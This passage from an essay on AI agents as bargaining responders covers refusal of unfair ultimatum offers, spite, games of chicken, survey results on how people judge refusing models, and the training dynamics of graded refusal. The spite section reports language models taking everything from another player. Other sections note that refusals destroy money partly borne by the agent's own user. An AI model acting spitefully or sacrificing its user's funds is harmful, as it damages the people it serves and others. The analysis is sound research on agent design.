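Refusal may also be a better investment for a widely used model than for a person. Suppose one refusal costs 2 euros and leads proposers to raise four later offers from 2 to 5 euros, a total gain of 12 euros. A person who receives one in a thousand offers gets back about a cent on average. If copies of one model receive a fifth of offers, their users get back 2.40 euros on average, more than the refusal cost. This assumes that proposers know they are dealing with copies of the same model, or at least learn from its refusals.

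*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) gives a different reason to keep the disposition to refuse. It models a population of people and AI agents who play one-off ultimatum games, and compares AI agents that are fair to everyone with agents that adapt to enforce fairness. The adaptive agents did better over a wide range of settings, and considerably fewer of them were needed to keep the population fair. The model is theoretical, and real people may respond differently to an AI that enforces fairness on them.

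### The danger of spiteful agents

Training an agent to refuse unfair offers could also make it spiteful. An agent that wants to harm others will refuse the same low offers as one that wants only to deter them, so a developer who checks only for refusal cannot tell which of the two the training has produced. Other situations can distinguish them, because a spiteful agent would also pay to hurt someone who had done nothing to it and would gladly carry out a threat that had already failed. Some language models already take everything from a player who has kept 16 points out of 30.

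Some training would favour spite. Suppose a developer scores two bargaining agents by how much more each earns than the other. An agent offered 4 euros out of 10 would finish 2 euros behind if it accepted and tied if it refused, so it learns to refuse anything below half. The same scoring should also teach it to pay 1 euro to destroy 2 of the other agent's, even without an unfair offer.

When both sides are firm, the result can be bad even if neither is spiteful. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied programs that could predict each other's choices and tried to steer each other's learning. The programs learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma but had much more trouble reaching a good outcome in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Sometimes they ended with the worst outcome for both. Willi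 and colleagues also tested chicken. Two of the older methods crashed, while COLA and several others swerved at high look-ahead rates, so the danger depends on the details of the learning rule.

An ultimatum responder faces the same danger if the proposer has learned never to back down. If two widely used models have different standards, every negotiation between their copies could fail in the same way, whereas a person with an unreasonable standard ruins only their own bargains.

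### How people judge an AI that refuses

Users and the people they deal with also have to tolerate an agent that turns down money. Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people think machines have less right than people to punish unfairness. In October 2025, they asked 1,001 people in the United States how socially appropriate it was for a responder to refuse each possible offer from a human proposer. The responder was a person for some participants and a language model acting on a person's behalf for others.

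The researchers had expected participants to judge the model more harshly than a person, but across all offers participants rated its refusals as no less appropriate (p = 0.171).

The result is less clear for the lowest offers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's refusals of 0, 1 and 2 scored about 0.1 lower than a person's. None of these differences was significant after correcting for the number of tests, although a difference did appear for offers of 0 and 2 in an additional regression. People may be slightly prejudiced against machines that refuse, in the cases where refusing is most useful. Participants were rating a refusal by somebody else's program, and might feel differently about a program that had just given up their own money.

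A third group in the same experiment rated refusals of a program's offers. Their ratings were higher than those for refusing a person's offers only when the offer was more than half. For low offers, the ratings did not clearly differ.

### Would graded refusal satisfy both sides?

Graded refusal, in which the responder rejects an unfair offer just often enough to make it unprofitable, seems to answer both concerns. The proposer has no reason to commit to such an offer, and the responder does not need to want him to lose. An agent that refuses only to deter greed would accept the same offer if a lottery had generated it or if refusing would not affect the proposer.

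Refusals still destroy money under this rule, and an AI agent's user bears part of the loss. The developer also has to supply a reasonable standard of fairness.

Ordinary reward training also removes graded refusal, the less destructive form, about ten times as fast as the harsher one. The learning step is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, and graded refusal keeps p near there. Under the graded rule, a responder accepts 1 euro out of 10 about 56% of the time. At the learning rate used earlier, training on fixed offers of 1 euro would raise this to 90% in about 124 steps, compared with more than 1,200 for a responder that began by accepting 1% of the time. The proposer who demands 9 euros would by then earn 8.10 on average instead of just under 5.

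A fixed reward for refusing doesn't teach graded refusal either. The responder learns to refuse every time if the reward is larger than the offer, and to accept every time if it is smaller. The developer would have to reward the responder for refusing at the right rate, or train it against proposers who adapt. In Willi and colleagues' game, a proposer makes the greedy offer of 2 dollars only when the responder accepts it more than 62.5% of the time. A responder that anticipates this has a reason to adopt a policy of graded refusal, accepting just under 62.5% of the time, and no reason to refuse more often than that. It is still unknown whether a language model trained this way would learn the policy without also learning to enjoy the proposer's loss.
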